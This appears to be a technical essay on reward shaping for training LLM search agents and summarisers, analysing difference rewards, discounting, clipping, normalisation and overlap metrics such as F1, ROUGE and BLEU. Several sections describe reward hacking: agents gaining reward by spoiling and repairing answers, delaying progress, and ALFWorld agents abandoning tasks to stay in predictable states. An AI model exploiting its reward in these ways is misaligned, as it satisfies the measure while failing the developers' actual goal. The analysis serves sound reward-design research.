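A program can avoid sampling by computing how probable the reference answer is under some model, given the evidence so far. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use the potential

Φ(state) = log of the total probability that the evaluator gives to the accepted answers

and reward each search with α times the change in Φ. The evaluator is a copy of the policy that stays frozen between periodic updates, so Φ is a fixed function of the state during each episode. Their derivation sets the last potential to zero, which means that errors in Φ should not change the objective. The scoring adds about 12% to the computation of a training step.

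With step rewards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 41.71 exact match over seven benchmarks, compared with 37.28 for PPO with a reward only at the end. Using Llama 3.1 8B as the evaluator reduced exact match to 29.0, and using a smaller Qwen model that Xie and colleagues had already trained with their method reduced it to 30.0, both far below the result without step rewards. If the last potential was zero in these runs too, a changed objective cannot explain the drop, so a mismatched evaluator can apparently lower scores this much just by making the updates noisier. Keeping the first copy of the policy as the evaluator for the whole run was worse than replacing it every 200 steps, but still better than having no step rewards.

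That last result conflicts with the ablation of OASES, where a frozen 7-billion-parameter evaluator lowered scores. The comparison runs may partly explain the conflict, since two other groups found TIPS weaker than Search-R1, an agent trained only on its final answers. Zhang and colleagues measured an average F1 of 38.82 for TIPS and 42.05 for Search-R1. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, measured exact match of 38.2 for TIPS and 39.6 for Search-R1 with one model, and 40.9 and 45.6 with another.

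IGPO, the method of Wang and colleagues in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, also rewards changes in the probability of the reference answer, but uses the current policy as the evaluator. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a final-answer reward in five combinations of model and query format. IGPO scored higher in one, by 0.47 points of exact match. With Qwen3-8B and that model's usual query format, IGPO scored 49.12, against 49.49 for the final-answer reward. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which has not been trained to follow instructions, it scored 29.70 against 45.52. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a model makes poor use of the evidence in its prompt, so the probability it gives to the right answer is mostly noise.

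Even with a better model, these rewards are only loosely related to the final result. *CIGPO* (2026), which uses a similar measure, reports an average total information gain of 4.06 in episodes with a mostly correct answer, 2.10 in episodes with a well-formed wrong answer, and 2.97 in episodes that ended in an invalid format. *CIGPO* also cautions that a high gain may reflect an easy question instead of good use of the evidence.

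*TRACE* (2026) keeps its evaluator frozen and combines the step rewards with a final-answer reward. Zhang and colleagues object that a frozen evaluator falls behind the policy, while training an evaluator to give the reference answer a higher probability teaches it the answer before the evidence supports it. Rewarding sampled answers has a weaker version of the same risk. OASES reinforces correct guesses made from the question alone, and if a model memorised its training answers this way, its searches could no longer earn rewards for improving those answers.

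Park and colleagues avoid the gap between the last intermediate answer and the final one by separating searching from answering. A searcher gathers evidence, and after every search a generator either answers from it or declines because the evidence is insufficient. The searcher's score is 1 if a simple text match indicates that the evidence is sufficient and the generator answers, and 0 otherwise. The reward for each search is the change in this score. Since the same generator also writes the final answer, the rewards add up to the searcher's final score minus its starting score.

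With Qwen3-8B, this system reached an average exact match of 47.2, compared with 45.6 for the best alternatives. Scoring the searcher on whether the generator's answer was correct lowered the result by 1.6 points, possibly because good searches then lost reward whenever the generator made a mistake. These runs used one model as both searcher and generator, as in OASES. In another test, training separate parameters for each role gave slightly worse results early in training but better results later, so sharing parameters in OASES may also worsen its results later in training.

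When the training data list the passages that support each answer, the program doesn't need an evaluator. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 14,000 questions annotated this way and measured the share of subquestions for which the agent had retrieved all the supporting passages. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. Average F1 was 51.25 with the final-answer reward alone, 52.64 when they added total coverage to each episode's reward, and 54.34 when they instead gave extra credit to queries that found new evidence. These signals contain no sampling noise, but they require annotated evidence. They directly measure what the agent found, while *AutoSearch* and OASES measure it only through the answers the model can produce from it.

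## Discounting, clipping, best-so-far scoring and normalisation

Developers often adjust the difference reward by discounting it, dropping its negative values, measuring the change from a different earlier answer, or rescaling it at each step. Each of these adjustments leaves some intermediate scores in the total, and those remaining terms show what the adjusted reward favours.

### A discount on plain differences

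With a discount factor γ below 1, the return from plain differences is

(M_1 − M_0) + γ(M_2 − M_1) + … + γ^(T−1)(M_T − M_{T−1})

An intermediate score M_t has a weight of γ^(t−1) in one reward and −γ^t in the next, which leaves (1 − γ)γ^(t−1). Collecting the terms gives

γ^(T−1)M_T − M_0 + (1 − γ) × [M_1 + γM_2 + … + γ^(T−2)M_{T−1}]

The weights on M_1 to M_T add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the scores after each step, minus the starting score. It equals the expected improvement if, after each step before the last, a user has a 1 − γ chance of interrupting the agent and taking its current answer. At γ = 0.95, the final answer has 90% of the weight in a three-step episode, 63% in a ten-step episode, and 8% in a fifty-step episode.

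Two agents that both start from a score of 0 show the effect at γ = 0.95:

| Scores after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Discounted differences | Discounted final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.542 |
| 0, 0, 0.65 | 0.587 | 0.587 |

The second agent gives the better final answer and gets the higher final-answer reward, even with the discount. But the first agent gets the higher reward from discounted differences, because it had a good answer earlier. The second agent would need a final score above 0.665 to overtake it.

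The first agent would also have earned 0.600 from discounted differences if it had stopped after one step. With the discounted final-answer reward, stopping then would have raised its return from 0.542 to 0.600. Discounted differences therefore encourage an agent to improve its answer early, but do not reward it for stopping once the answer no longer improves.

With discounting, an improvement that the agent later loses also raises the return, and a dip lowers it even if the agent fully recovers. In the running example (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), the dip from 0.8 to 0.5 and back lowers the return by about 0.03 at this discount. A developer whose users may interrupt the agent might want all these effects. Otherwise, setting γ to 1 or using the matching shaping term derived earlier removes them.

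### Choosing sentences for a summary

*Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses discounted differences of this kind. An extractor picks sentences from a news article one at a time until it chooses to stop, and an abstractor rewrites each one more briefly. The extractor's reward for each choice is the resulting change in the ROUGE-L of the summary so far, measured against the whole reference summary.

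Bae and colleagues state that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, citing the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. That is true at γ = 1, but they trained with γ = 0.95. They also gave the stop action a reward of 0.08 times the ROUGE-L of the finished summary, to make stopping easier to learn. Without a discount, this would only multiply the final score by 1.08. With the discount, the order in which the score builds up matters:

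| ROUGE-L after sentences 1 and 2 | Return, including the stop reward |
|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40 | 0.424 |
| 0.15, 0.405 | 0.421 |

The extractor receives more reward for the summary with the lower final score. Summaries contain only a few sentences, so this happens only when the final scores are close.

The stop reward and the discount together also act as a very small penalty on each sentence. If the summary scores M now, another sentence is worth adding only if it raises the score above 1.0037 × M. For a summary scoring 0.390, that means an increase to about 0.3915, whereas a discounted final-answer reward would require an increase to 0.411.

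They trained and tested the system on CNN/Daily Mail, which contains more than 300,000 news articles with short highlights as reference summaries. For comparison, they trained the same model with an older sentence-level reward, which scores each chosen sentence against a single sentence of the reference. Those rewards do not add up to the summary's score.

| Training of the extractor | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
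|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 40.14 | 17.87 | 37.83 |
| Sentence-level reward | 40.82 | 18.63 | 38.41 |
| Differences in summary score | 40.85 | 18.77 | 38.44 |
| Sentence-level reward, with reranking | 41.58 | 18.72 | 39.31 |
| Differences in summary score, with reranking | 41.90 | 19.08 | 39.64 |

Without reranking, a step that reduces repetition between sentences, the differences improved ROUGE-1 by only 0.03. Elsewhere the paper gives 41.00 for what appears to be the same model, so a gap of 0.03 means little. With reranking, the differences improved all three scores by 0.32 to 0.36. On New York Times articles, reinforcement learning with the differences raised ROUGE-1 from 44.41 to 46.63, but there was no run with the sentence-level reward to compare with.

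Bae and colleagues also asked people to rank their full system's summaries of 20 articles against those of two earlier systems. Their system received 66 points for relevance, while the earlier systems received 58 and 56. All three scored almost the same for readability. None of these experiments compares the step rewards with a single reward for the finished summary, so they do not test whether the step rewards preserve the objective or speed up learning.

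### Crediting a step only with its own change

In the extreme case, the discount factor between steps is 0 and credit is greedy. Each action's weight is M_t − M_{t−1}, with no contribution from later rewards, so training favours the action that most improves the answer at that step.

The loss from greedy credit depends on the task. Bae and colleagues measured something close to it for summaries. They had the trained abstractor rewrite every sentence of each article, then used the reference summary to search for the best selection of rewritten sentences. Adding the most helpful sentence at each step reached a ROUGE-L of 52.64, and trying all combinations of up to five sentences reached 52.89. The true gap may be larger because of the five-sentence limit, but greedy selection seems to lose little here, since a useful sentence usually adds overlap as soon as it enters the summary.

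Search questions are often different. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. Searching for the director's name leaves the answer's score at 0, and a second search for the birthplace raises it to 1. Searching first for where the film was shot allows a partly correct guess that scores 0.4, but later searches don't improve it. Greedy credit gives the name search 0 and the location search 0.4, while the full reward-to-go gives them 1 and 0.4.

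*MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) credits such first steps without passing later rewards back. Its model answers questions about long documents by adding passages to an evidence memory, linking them and dropping them. The memory's value depends on the probability that a frozen model assigns to the reference answer given those passages. The reward for adding a passage is 0.6 times the immediate change in value (within a limit), plus 0.4 times the value that the final memory would lose without it. A passage that becomes useful only in combination with a later one therefore still receives some reward. With Qwen2.5-14B, the method scored 43.5 on the LongBench v2 benchmark, compared with 38.8 for training on the final answer alone. The gain comes from the whole design, which also includes rewards for links.

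*TRIP-Bench* (2026), which trains agents for long conversations with users, deliberately uses greedy credit. It subtracts the previous turn's score from each turn's score, normalises the result across attempts, and does not pass advantages between turns. Greedy credit may do less harm there, since every turn responds to a new message from the user. If the previous turn was infeasible, it instead subtracts the highest score that any attempt in the group reached on that turn. The difference then does not measure the attempt's own progress, and the scores would not cancel even if they were summed.

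### Ignoring falls in the score

A developer might want to reward progress without punishing failed experiments, and so replace negative differences with 0. The rewards then add up to

(M_T − M_0) + the sum of all falls in the score

because every fall that the program ignores would otherwise have reduced the total. In the running example this is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The agent earned 0.3 more than it would have by keeping its first improvement, and it can repeat the trick. Over nine steps, an agent could go from 0.2 to 0.8, then fall to 0.5 and recover four times, for a total of 1.8.

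An agent can gain extra reward under this rule even if it never deliberately makes an answer worse. Suppose a search is useless, and the intermediate answers sampled before and after it are each right half the time, independently. The change is 1 in a quarter of cases, −1 in another quarter, and 0 otherwise. The average reward for a useless search is therefore 0 with plain differences but 0.25 with positive-only differences.

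An agent can still gain reward by lowering its score and then restoring it, even if rises and falls are limited to the same size. With a limit of 0.3 in each direction, an agent whose score falls by 0.6 in one step loses only 0.3 in reward. If the score then recovers in two steps of 0.3, the agent receives 0.6, for a net gain of 0.3.

Gao and Marttinen's rewards have a similar gap. Adding a misleading passage that lowers the memory's value by 0.1 gives a reward of −0.06, and removing it gives +0.1, so doing both yields a net reward of 0.04 before normalisation. Gao and Marttinen allow at most seven additions and three removals, partly to prevent what they call "degenerate add–drop loops". Their credit rule also provides some protection, because the reward for removing a passage is never credited to the action that added it.

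### Measuring from the best answer so far

*AutoSearch* subtracts the best earlier score instead of the previous one:

r_t = M_t − max(M_0, …, M_{t−1})

Let B_t be the best score up to and including step t. The reward can then be written as

r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) − (B_t − M_t)

The first bracket telescopes and the second does not, so the rewards add up to

(B_T − M_0) − Σ_t (B_t − M_t)

This is the gain in the best score, minus the shortfall from the best score at every step. The table compares the three rules on the running example:

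| Step | Score after | Plain difference | Positive differences only | Difference from the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under this rule, an agent cannot gain by spoiling an answer and then repairing it, because regaining an old score adds no reward. But the rule overcorrects by penalising the agent for the shortfall again at every step until the score recovers. In the example, stopping after step 2 gives the agent a total reward of 0.3 and an answer that scores 0.5, while continuing gives it a total reward of 0 and an answer that scores 0.8.

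*AutoSearch* combines this quality reward with several others, which limit the problem:

- The final answer earns 1 for an exact match, plus 0.1 for a valid format or −0.5 for an invalid one.
- A badly formed search, or one that retrieves the same information again, costs 0.05.
- If an intermediate answer is exactly right after n searches, those n searches share a reward of 0.4, minus 0.05 for each of them. Later searches cost 0.1 each.
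- If no intermediate answer is ever right, each search earns 0.025.

With only the exact-match and quality rewards, the agent at step 2 of the example should continue if that raises its chance of an exact match by more than 30 percentage points. A final-answer reward without a step cost would make any increase worthwhile.

The trained agents were more accurate than the alternatives and used fewer searches. With Qwen2.5-3B, *AutoSearch* reached an average exact match of 44.3 over six benchmarks with 1.36 searches per question, while the best other method reached 37.0 with 1.82. With the 7-billion-parameter model, *AutoSearch* reached 48.0 with 1.27 searches, and the best other method reached 46.8 with 2.36.

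Removing one reward at a time from the smaller model gave these F1 scores:

| Rewards | Average of six benchmarks | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.4 | 52.2 | 50.5 |
| Without format and exact-match rewards | 48.9 | 49.3 | 44.5 |
| Without the efficiency reward | 51.3 | 53.7 | 46.8 |
| Without the quality reward | 48.7 | 50.4 | 43.2 |

The quality reward mattered most on HotpotQA, where questions need several facts. It also led the agent to search more (1.83 searches per question on Bamboogle, compared with 1.25 without it), so the penalty for shortfalls did not make the agent give up early overall. The ablation did not include a run with plain differences, so it does not show whether measuring from the best score is better than measuring from the last one.

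Another test used GRPO to train on the sum of each episode's rewards. Average exact match was 44.5, compared with 44.3 for PPO with step-by-step rewards. If the rewards had been plain differences in score, with a fixed starting score, training on their sum would have been identical to training on the final score. Here the sum contains more than the final score, so it can change behaviour even when it is given only at the end. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the total reward, and little from its timing.

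### Sharing a later gain with earlier steps

*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* splits a model's reasoning into steps at words such as "so" and "wait", samples five answers from each split, and rewards changes in accuracy. A step that leaves accuracy unchanged receives the next change within the following four steps, multiplied by 0.7 for each step of distance.

Suppose accuracy stays at 0 for four steps and rises to 1 on the fifth. The rewards are 0.24, 0.34, 0.49, 0.70 and 1, which add up to 2.77. A model that reaches the answer in a single step gets only 1, so the rule favours delay before an improvement. Losing the right answer and then recovering it can also increase the total reward, because a sudden fall from 1 to 0 subtracts 1, while a recovery after four flat steps adds 2.77.

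In training, however, the responses became shorter. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the same number of training steps in each run:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7% | 9,127 |
| PPO without step rewards | 46.0% | 7,675 |
| PPO with plain differences in accuracy | 45.5% | 5,820 |
| PPO with differences and look-ahead | 46.2% | 4,502 |

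One explanation is that most of the wasted steps came after the model had found the answer. The paper describes a model that repeatedly rechecks a simple count and ends up with the wrong total. After the right answer, a step that leaves the score unchanged gets no credit from later gains, and it takes part of the penalty if accuracy then falls. The incentive to delay applies only before a gain, and the model may not have learned to exploit it in the time available.

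The effect of plain differences is harder to explain, because a useless step earns 0 and the undiscounted total does not depend on length. The effect may come partly from penalties for steps that turned a right answer into a wrong one, from a discount, or from a λ below 1 in the advantage estimate.

### Normalising each step separately

Basic GRPO uses only the total reward, not how it is divided between steps. Some variants therefore normalise each step's reward before adding the rewards up. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes one such variant, *MT-GRPO*. At each turn, MT-GRPO subtracts the mean reward across all attempts from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. An attempt's advantage at a turn is the sum of its normalised rewards from that turn onwards, plus its normalised outcome reward.

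For difference rewards, dividing by a separate standard deviation at each step breaks the cancellation. If σ_t is the standard deviation at step t, an intermediate score M_t enters the sum with a weight of

1/σ_t − 1/σ_{t+1}

This is zero only if the rewards at both steps are equally spread out. Two attempts that start from 0 show how far the result can stray:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
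|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A, score after the step | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | |
| Attempt B, score after the step | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Attempt A, difference | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Attempt B, difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Attempt A, normalised | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Attempt B, normalised | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

With only two attempts, the normalised rewards are 1 and −1, however small the gap. Suppose attempt A's reward is 0.01 higher than attempt B's at each of the first two steps and 0.60 lower at the third. A still has the higher total after normalisation, because the score after step 2 has 59 times the weight of the final score. Training then makes A's first action more likely and B's less likely, although B gives a much better answer. Larger groups give less extreme values, but the weights still differ from step to step.

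Pooling the rewards of all steps and attempts, with one mean μ and one standard deviation σ, avoids this. The normalised rewards of an episode with T steps then add up to

(M_T − M_0)/σ − Tμ/σ

If all episodes have the same length, the last term is a constant. *SocialRL* (2026) proves a corresponding result for any turn rewards: as the group grows, the pooled version approaches the ordinary policy gradient, up to a positive scale factor. If episodes differ in length, the last term subtracts μ/σ for every step. With an average reward of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, it subtracts 0.33 per step on the normalised scale. If the average reward is negative, the term adds to the total for each extra step. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) also pools all turns, so that larger turn rewards keep their relative size.

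Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, argue for normalising each turn separately. Like IGPO, they train search agents on changes in the probability of the reference answer, but IGPO normalises all turns together. The first search usually brings the largest gain simply because it comes first, and normalising them together credits this advantage as if it reflected skill. They also found that attempts at the same question have more similar contexts at the same turn than at different turns, though same-turn similarity fell from 0.86 at turn 1 to 0.42 at turn 5.

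Their ablation with Qwen3-4B gives exact match averaged over four benchmarks with multi-step questions:

| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| GRPO, final-answer reward only | 46.02 |
| IGPO, pooled normalisation | 44.88 |
| Separate normalisation for each turn | 46.27 |
| The same, with sums rescaled for the number of turns | 46.71 |
| The same, with update limits that depend on each turn's gain | 48.06 |

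Separate normalisation scored 1.39 points higher than pooling, but only matched GRPO without step rewards. The ablation also changes both the mean and the standard deviation at once. Subtracting each turn's own mean removes the advantage of the first search and is almost a harmless baseline, but dividing by each turn's own standard deviation distorts the sum. Subtracting the mean without dividing might keep the benefit and avoid the distortion, but Chen and colleagues do not test this.

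*EG-GRPO* (2026) sums the discounted rewards first, then normalises the resulting reward-to-go. In this order, the differences still cancel when there is no discounting. In the example, the reward-to-go from step 1 is 0.22 for attempt A and 0.80 for attempt B. Normalising changes these to −1 and 1, correctly ranking B above A.

### When normalisation amplifies a small reward

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small step reward dominate training. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld, with a reward of 10 for success. At each step, the agent also predicted its next observation and received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These extra rewards telescope, so they change an episode's total by at most 0.1.

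The training program, though, normalised individual step rewards rather than totals. It pooled the step rewards from all attempts at a task and divided each one by their standard deviation. If every attempt failed, the rewards for success were all 0, so the step rewards differed only because of the predictions and a small penalty for invalid actions. The division then scaled these differences up to advantages of 5 to 9, positive or negative. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference, because the standard deviation shrank with it.

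| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Random reward with the same variance | 23.4% |
| Prediction reward, no division by standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by standard deviation | 52.6% |

The agents with the prediction reward learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly, and stopped completing tasks. Removing only the division fixed this, although the prediction reward still did not help.

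A fixed reference answer gives an agent less room for this kind of exploit, because the agent can't raise its score by becoming more predictable. But the random reward also halved the success rate, and differences between sampled intermediate answers are very noisy. If all attempts at a question end with a score of 0, small changes in score along the way could be amplified in the same way.

### The cost of an extra step

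With undiscounted plain differences, a step that leaves the score unchanged earns 0, so an agent that has found its best answer gets the same return whether it stops or makes ten more searches. The same is true of the final-answer reward. The extra searches still cost the developer money for computation and make users wait longer.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a cost c for every step, which changes the return to

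M_T − M_0 − cT

The agent should then continue only if it expects the rest of the episode to raise its score by more than c per step. At c = 0.05, an answer that scores 0.60 after one step counts as 0.55, and one that scores 0.65 after three steps counts as 0.50. This objective differs from the final score alone, but the developer has explicitly chosen how much score to trade for each step. If the final-answer reward includes the same penalty, the two returns still differ only by M_0, so the equivalence still holds.

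The same penalty per search may not suit every question. *AutoSearch* reports a test in which Qwen2.5-14B had to make a fixed number of searches. On Natural Questions, accuracy was close to its peak after one search. On Bamboogle, it rose until the third search and then fell. A penalty high enough to prevent a second search on easy questions could also stop the agent from finishing hard ones.

The efficiency reward in *AutoSearch* deals with this by subtracting 0.1 only for searches after the first correct intermediate answer. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter agent made 3.28 searches per question instead of 1.36, and exact match was one point lower. But the penalty depends on a sampled answer, so a lucky guess can make a search count as unnecessary before the agent has found the evidence.

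## What overlap scores get wrong and how the step rewards pass it on

Even when the step rewards add up to M_T − M_0, training on them optimises only M. Treating M as a measure of answer quality assumes that the reference answer is correct and complete, and that a good answer uses the same words as the reference. Both the final-answer reward and the difference reward depend on these assumptions, and the difference reward also needs sensible scores for unfinished answers.

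### Right answers in the wrong words

The table scores two more answers against the reference "police killed the gunman":

| Answer | Token F1, articles removed | ROUGE-L, equal weights | BLEU, add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "officers shot the attacker dead" | 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| "the gunman killed police" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The first answer means the same as the reference and the second means the opposite, yet the second scores higher on all three metrics. Token F1 ignores word order, so it gives the second answer a perfect score.

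Formatting can matter as much as wording. Against the reference "April 14, 1955", the answer "14 April 1955" has an F1 of 1, but "1955-04-14" has an F1 of 0 because the standard preparation deletes the hyphens and leaves the single token "19550414".

A useful clarification also lowers F1. In the Warsaw example, the agent could answer "Warsaw, Poland, then part of the Russian Empire". This contains the whole reference answer, but it has seven tokens once "the" is removed, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (7 + 2) = 0.44. An agent that revises "Warsaw, Poland" into this fuller answer gets a difference reward of −0.56. Scoring recall alone would remove the penalty, but the agent could then add any number of wrong or irrelevant words without lowering its score.

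Collecting several reference answers per question reduces these problems if the references cover the wordings that good answers use. It doesn't help with a clarification that none of the references contains.

### Scores of unfinished text

Suppose a model copies a 20-word reference exactly, five words at a time. For simplicity, all the words are different and none is an article. Every step is equally good, but the difference rewards depend heavily on the score:

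| Score | Words 1–5 | Words 6–10 | Words 11–15 | Words 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, recall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Token F1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| BLEU | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GLEU | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With BLEU, precision is perfect throughout, so the uneven rewards come entirely from the brevity penalty, which is e^(1 − 20/5), or 0.05, after five words and e^(1 − 20/10), or 0.37, after ten. A model that got all of the first five words wrong would lose only 0.05 at that point. Token F1 has the opposite bias, because each new match adds less as the answer gets longer.

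GLEU gives the steps almost equal rewards because here it equals recall over runs of one to four words. The first step earns a little less because a five-word text contains relatively few longer runs.

Each of the four rows adds up to 1, so the uneven split doesn't change the objective, but it makes early scores poor predictors of the final score. After ten perfect words, a critic that uses the current BLEU score as its prediction would give 0.37 for a translation that ends at 1.

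### Which errors cancel

Errors in intermediate scores cancel when the step rewards are added up, but an error in the final score can change which policy is best. Suppose policy A's final answers have an average quality of 0.8 but lose 0.3 because they use different words from the references. Policy B's answers have an average quality of 0.6 but match the references' style and lose nothing. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6, so training favours B. Rewarding only the final answer would also favour B, and more frequent feedback can't correct the error.

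An intermediate error that cancels still adds noise to the weight on the next step. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is unrelated to the rest of that weight, it adds 0.09 to the variance. For the hypothetical agent that builds on its answer, the variance would rise from 0.01 to 0.10, twice the 0.05 of the final-answer reward.

Adjustments that leave intermediate scores in the total, such as a discount on plain differences, also leave in their errors.

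### A birth date that was partly right

Zhang and colleagues publish two scored transcripts from OASES that show where such errors come from. In the first, the question is when the director of the film *The Opposite of Sex* was born, and the reference answer is "April 14, 1955".

The model first answered "April 20, 1962" from the question alone. One of the three tokens is correct, so F1 is 0.333. The first search returned the director's name, Don Roos, but not his birth date. The model then answered "April 14, 1950", which has two correct tokens and scores 0.667. The second search returned the full date, and the score rose to 1.

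Zhang and colleagues list a gain of one third for both the first search (+0.334) and the second (+0.333), with the difference due to rounding. They present the first gain as a reward for finding the director's name. That search was necessary, but its reward came from the guessed day changing from 20 to 14. The name may have helped the model partly remember the date, or the match may be a coincidence. We can't tell which from a single sampled answer.

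The table shows how the rewards would change with other guesses after the same first search:

| Guess after the first search | Reward for search 1 | Reward for search 2 | Reward-to-go from search 1 | Reward-to-go from search 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "April 14, 1950" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "April 20, 1962" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "June 3, 1950" | −0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

(OASES multiplies these values by 0.5 and adds 1 for the correct final answer.) With the full reward-to-go, the first search has the same weight in all three cases. The guess changes only the weight on the second search, where it is a baseline. If training instead credited the first search only with its own reward, the guess would determine whether that useful search was encouraged, ignored or discouraged.

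### A reference answer that is probably wrong

The second transcript asks where the director of *Legally Blonde* studied. The reference answer is "California Institute of the Arts".

| State | Intermediate answer | Words shared with the reference | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | "University of Southern California (USC)" | "of", "California" | 0.444 | |
| After a search that finds the director, Robert Luketic | "University of Melbourne" | "of" | 0.286 | −0.158 |
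| After a search that finds two other people | "Temple University" | none | 0 | −0.286 |

The first answer names the wrong university but still gets almost half of the full score, because two of its five tokens match the reference, which has four tokens without "the". Zhang and colleagues use the episode to show that searches that bring in misleading evidence receive negative rewards. That fits the second search, which returned pages on a Robert Lukens and a Robert S. Lasnik. But the first search correctly identified the director and still lost 0.158, because the next guess no longer contained the word "California".

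The reference answer is probably wrong. According to Screen Daily, a film trade publication, Luketic made his first film at the Victorian College of the Arts in Melbourne. AustLit, a database of Australian literature, also lists him as having studied there. The college is now part of the University of Melbourne, so the answer that lowered the score was the closest to the truth.

With "Victorian College of the Arts" as the reference, the first two answers would score 0.222 and 0.286, so the reward for the first search would be +0.064 instead of −0.158. This small gain would be accidental, because both answers share only the word "of" with the new reference and the second scores higher only because it is shorter.

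Even when the intermediate scores cancel, the final score remains in the total reward. Against the dataset's reference, an agent that gave the correct answer, "Victorian College of the Arts", would score 0.5 for the words "of" and "Arts", while one that answered "California Institute of the Arts" would score 1. The final answer in this episode was "UCLA", which scores 0 against both the dataset's reference and the correct answer.

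Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy, biased or incomplete final score can affect the step rewards derived from it. The overall effect depends on how often references are wrong, and two transcripts are too few to estimate that.

### Training on ROUGE and BLEU

Early experiments gave developers reason to distrust these scores as rewards. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a model to summarise news articles in three ways and had people rate the readability of the summaries from 1 to 10:

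| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 |
| ROUGE as the reward | 41.16 | 4.18 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE score and by far the least readable summaries. Adding ordinary training on reference summaries fixed this while keeping about half of the gain in ROUGE-1.

Google's translation researchers had a milder version of the problem in 2016. They used GLEU instead of BLEU as the reward, which fixed a technical fault in sentence-level scoring. Reinforcement learning then raised the test BLEU score for English to French from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings of the translations didn't improve, going from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6.

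More recent evidence is more favourable. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU to train language models to follow general instructions, a task with many acceptable answers. They first checked how often BLEU favours the response that people prefer. They scored about 900 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models, against reference answers written by other language models. For comparison, they used two reward models, networks trained on human preferences to score responses.

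| Method of choosing the better response | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model.) BLEU with five references came close to the reward models, but with one reference from a weak model it did worse than choosing the longer response. Gemini's references also did worse than those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave over 72% agreement. On average, Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues think unmatched words in a very long reference hide the differences between responses.

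They then trained three base models on 5,000 difficult prompts, mostly writing tasks. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, as judged by another language model:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
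| GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models. The two Qwen models scored 1.3 and 2.4 points lower with BLEU than with the reward model. Llama scored 0.6 points higher with BLEU, but imitation worked best for it. Computing BLEU was also up to 48 times faster than running the reward model.

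The outputs did not show the damage that Paulus and colleagues had found. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of responses from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. One annotator judged the BLEU-trained version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both annotators were co-authors, but they did not know which model had written which response. In an automatic check of factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained model did better than the other two on two datasets and about as well as the reward-model version on a third. It also scored about the same as that version on creative tasks, at 66.7 against 67.2.

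Chang and colleagues attribute the change from earlier results to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. They also found that BLEU agreed poorly with the reward models on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look very different. They warn that BLEU may also do badly on multilingual tasks.

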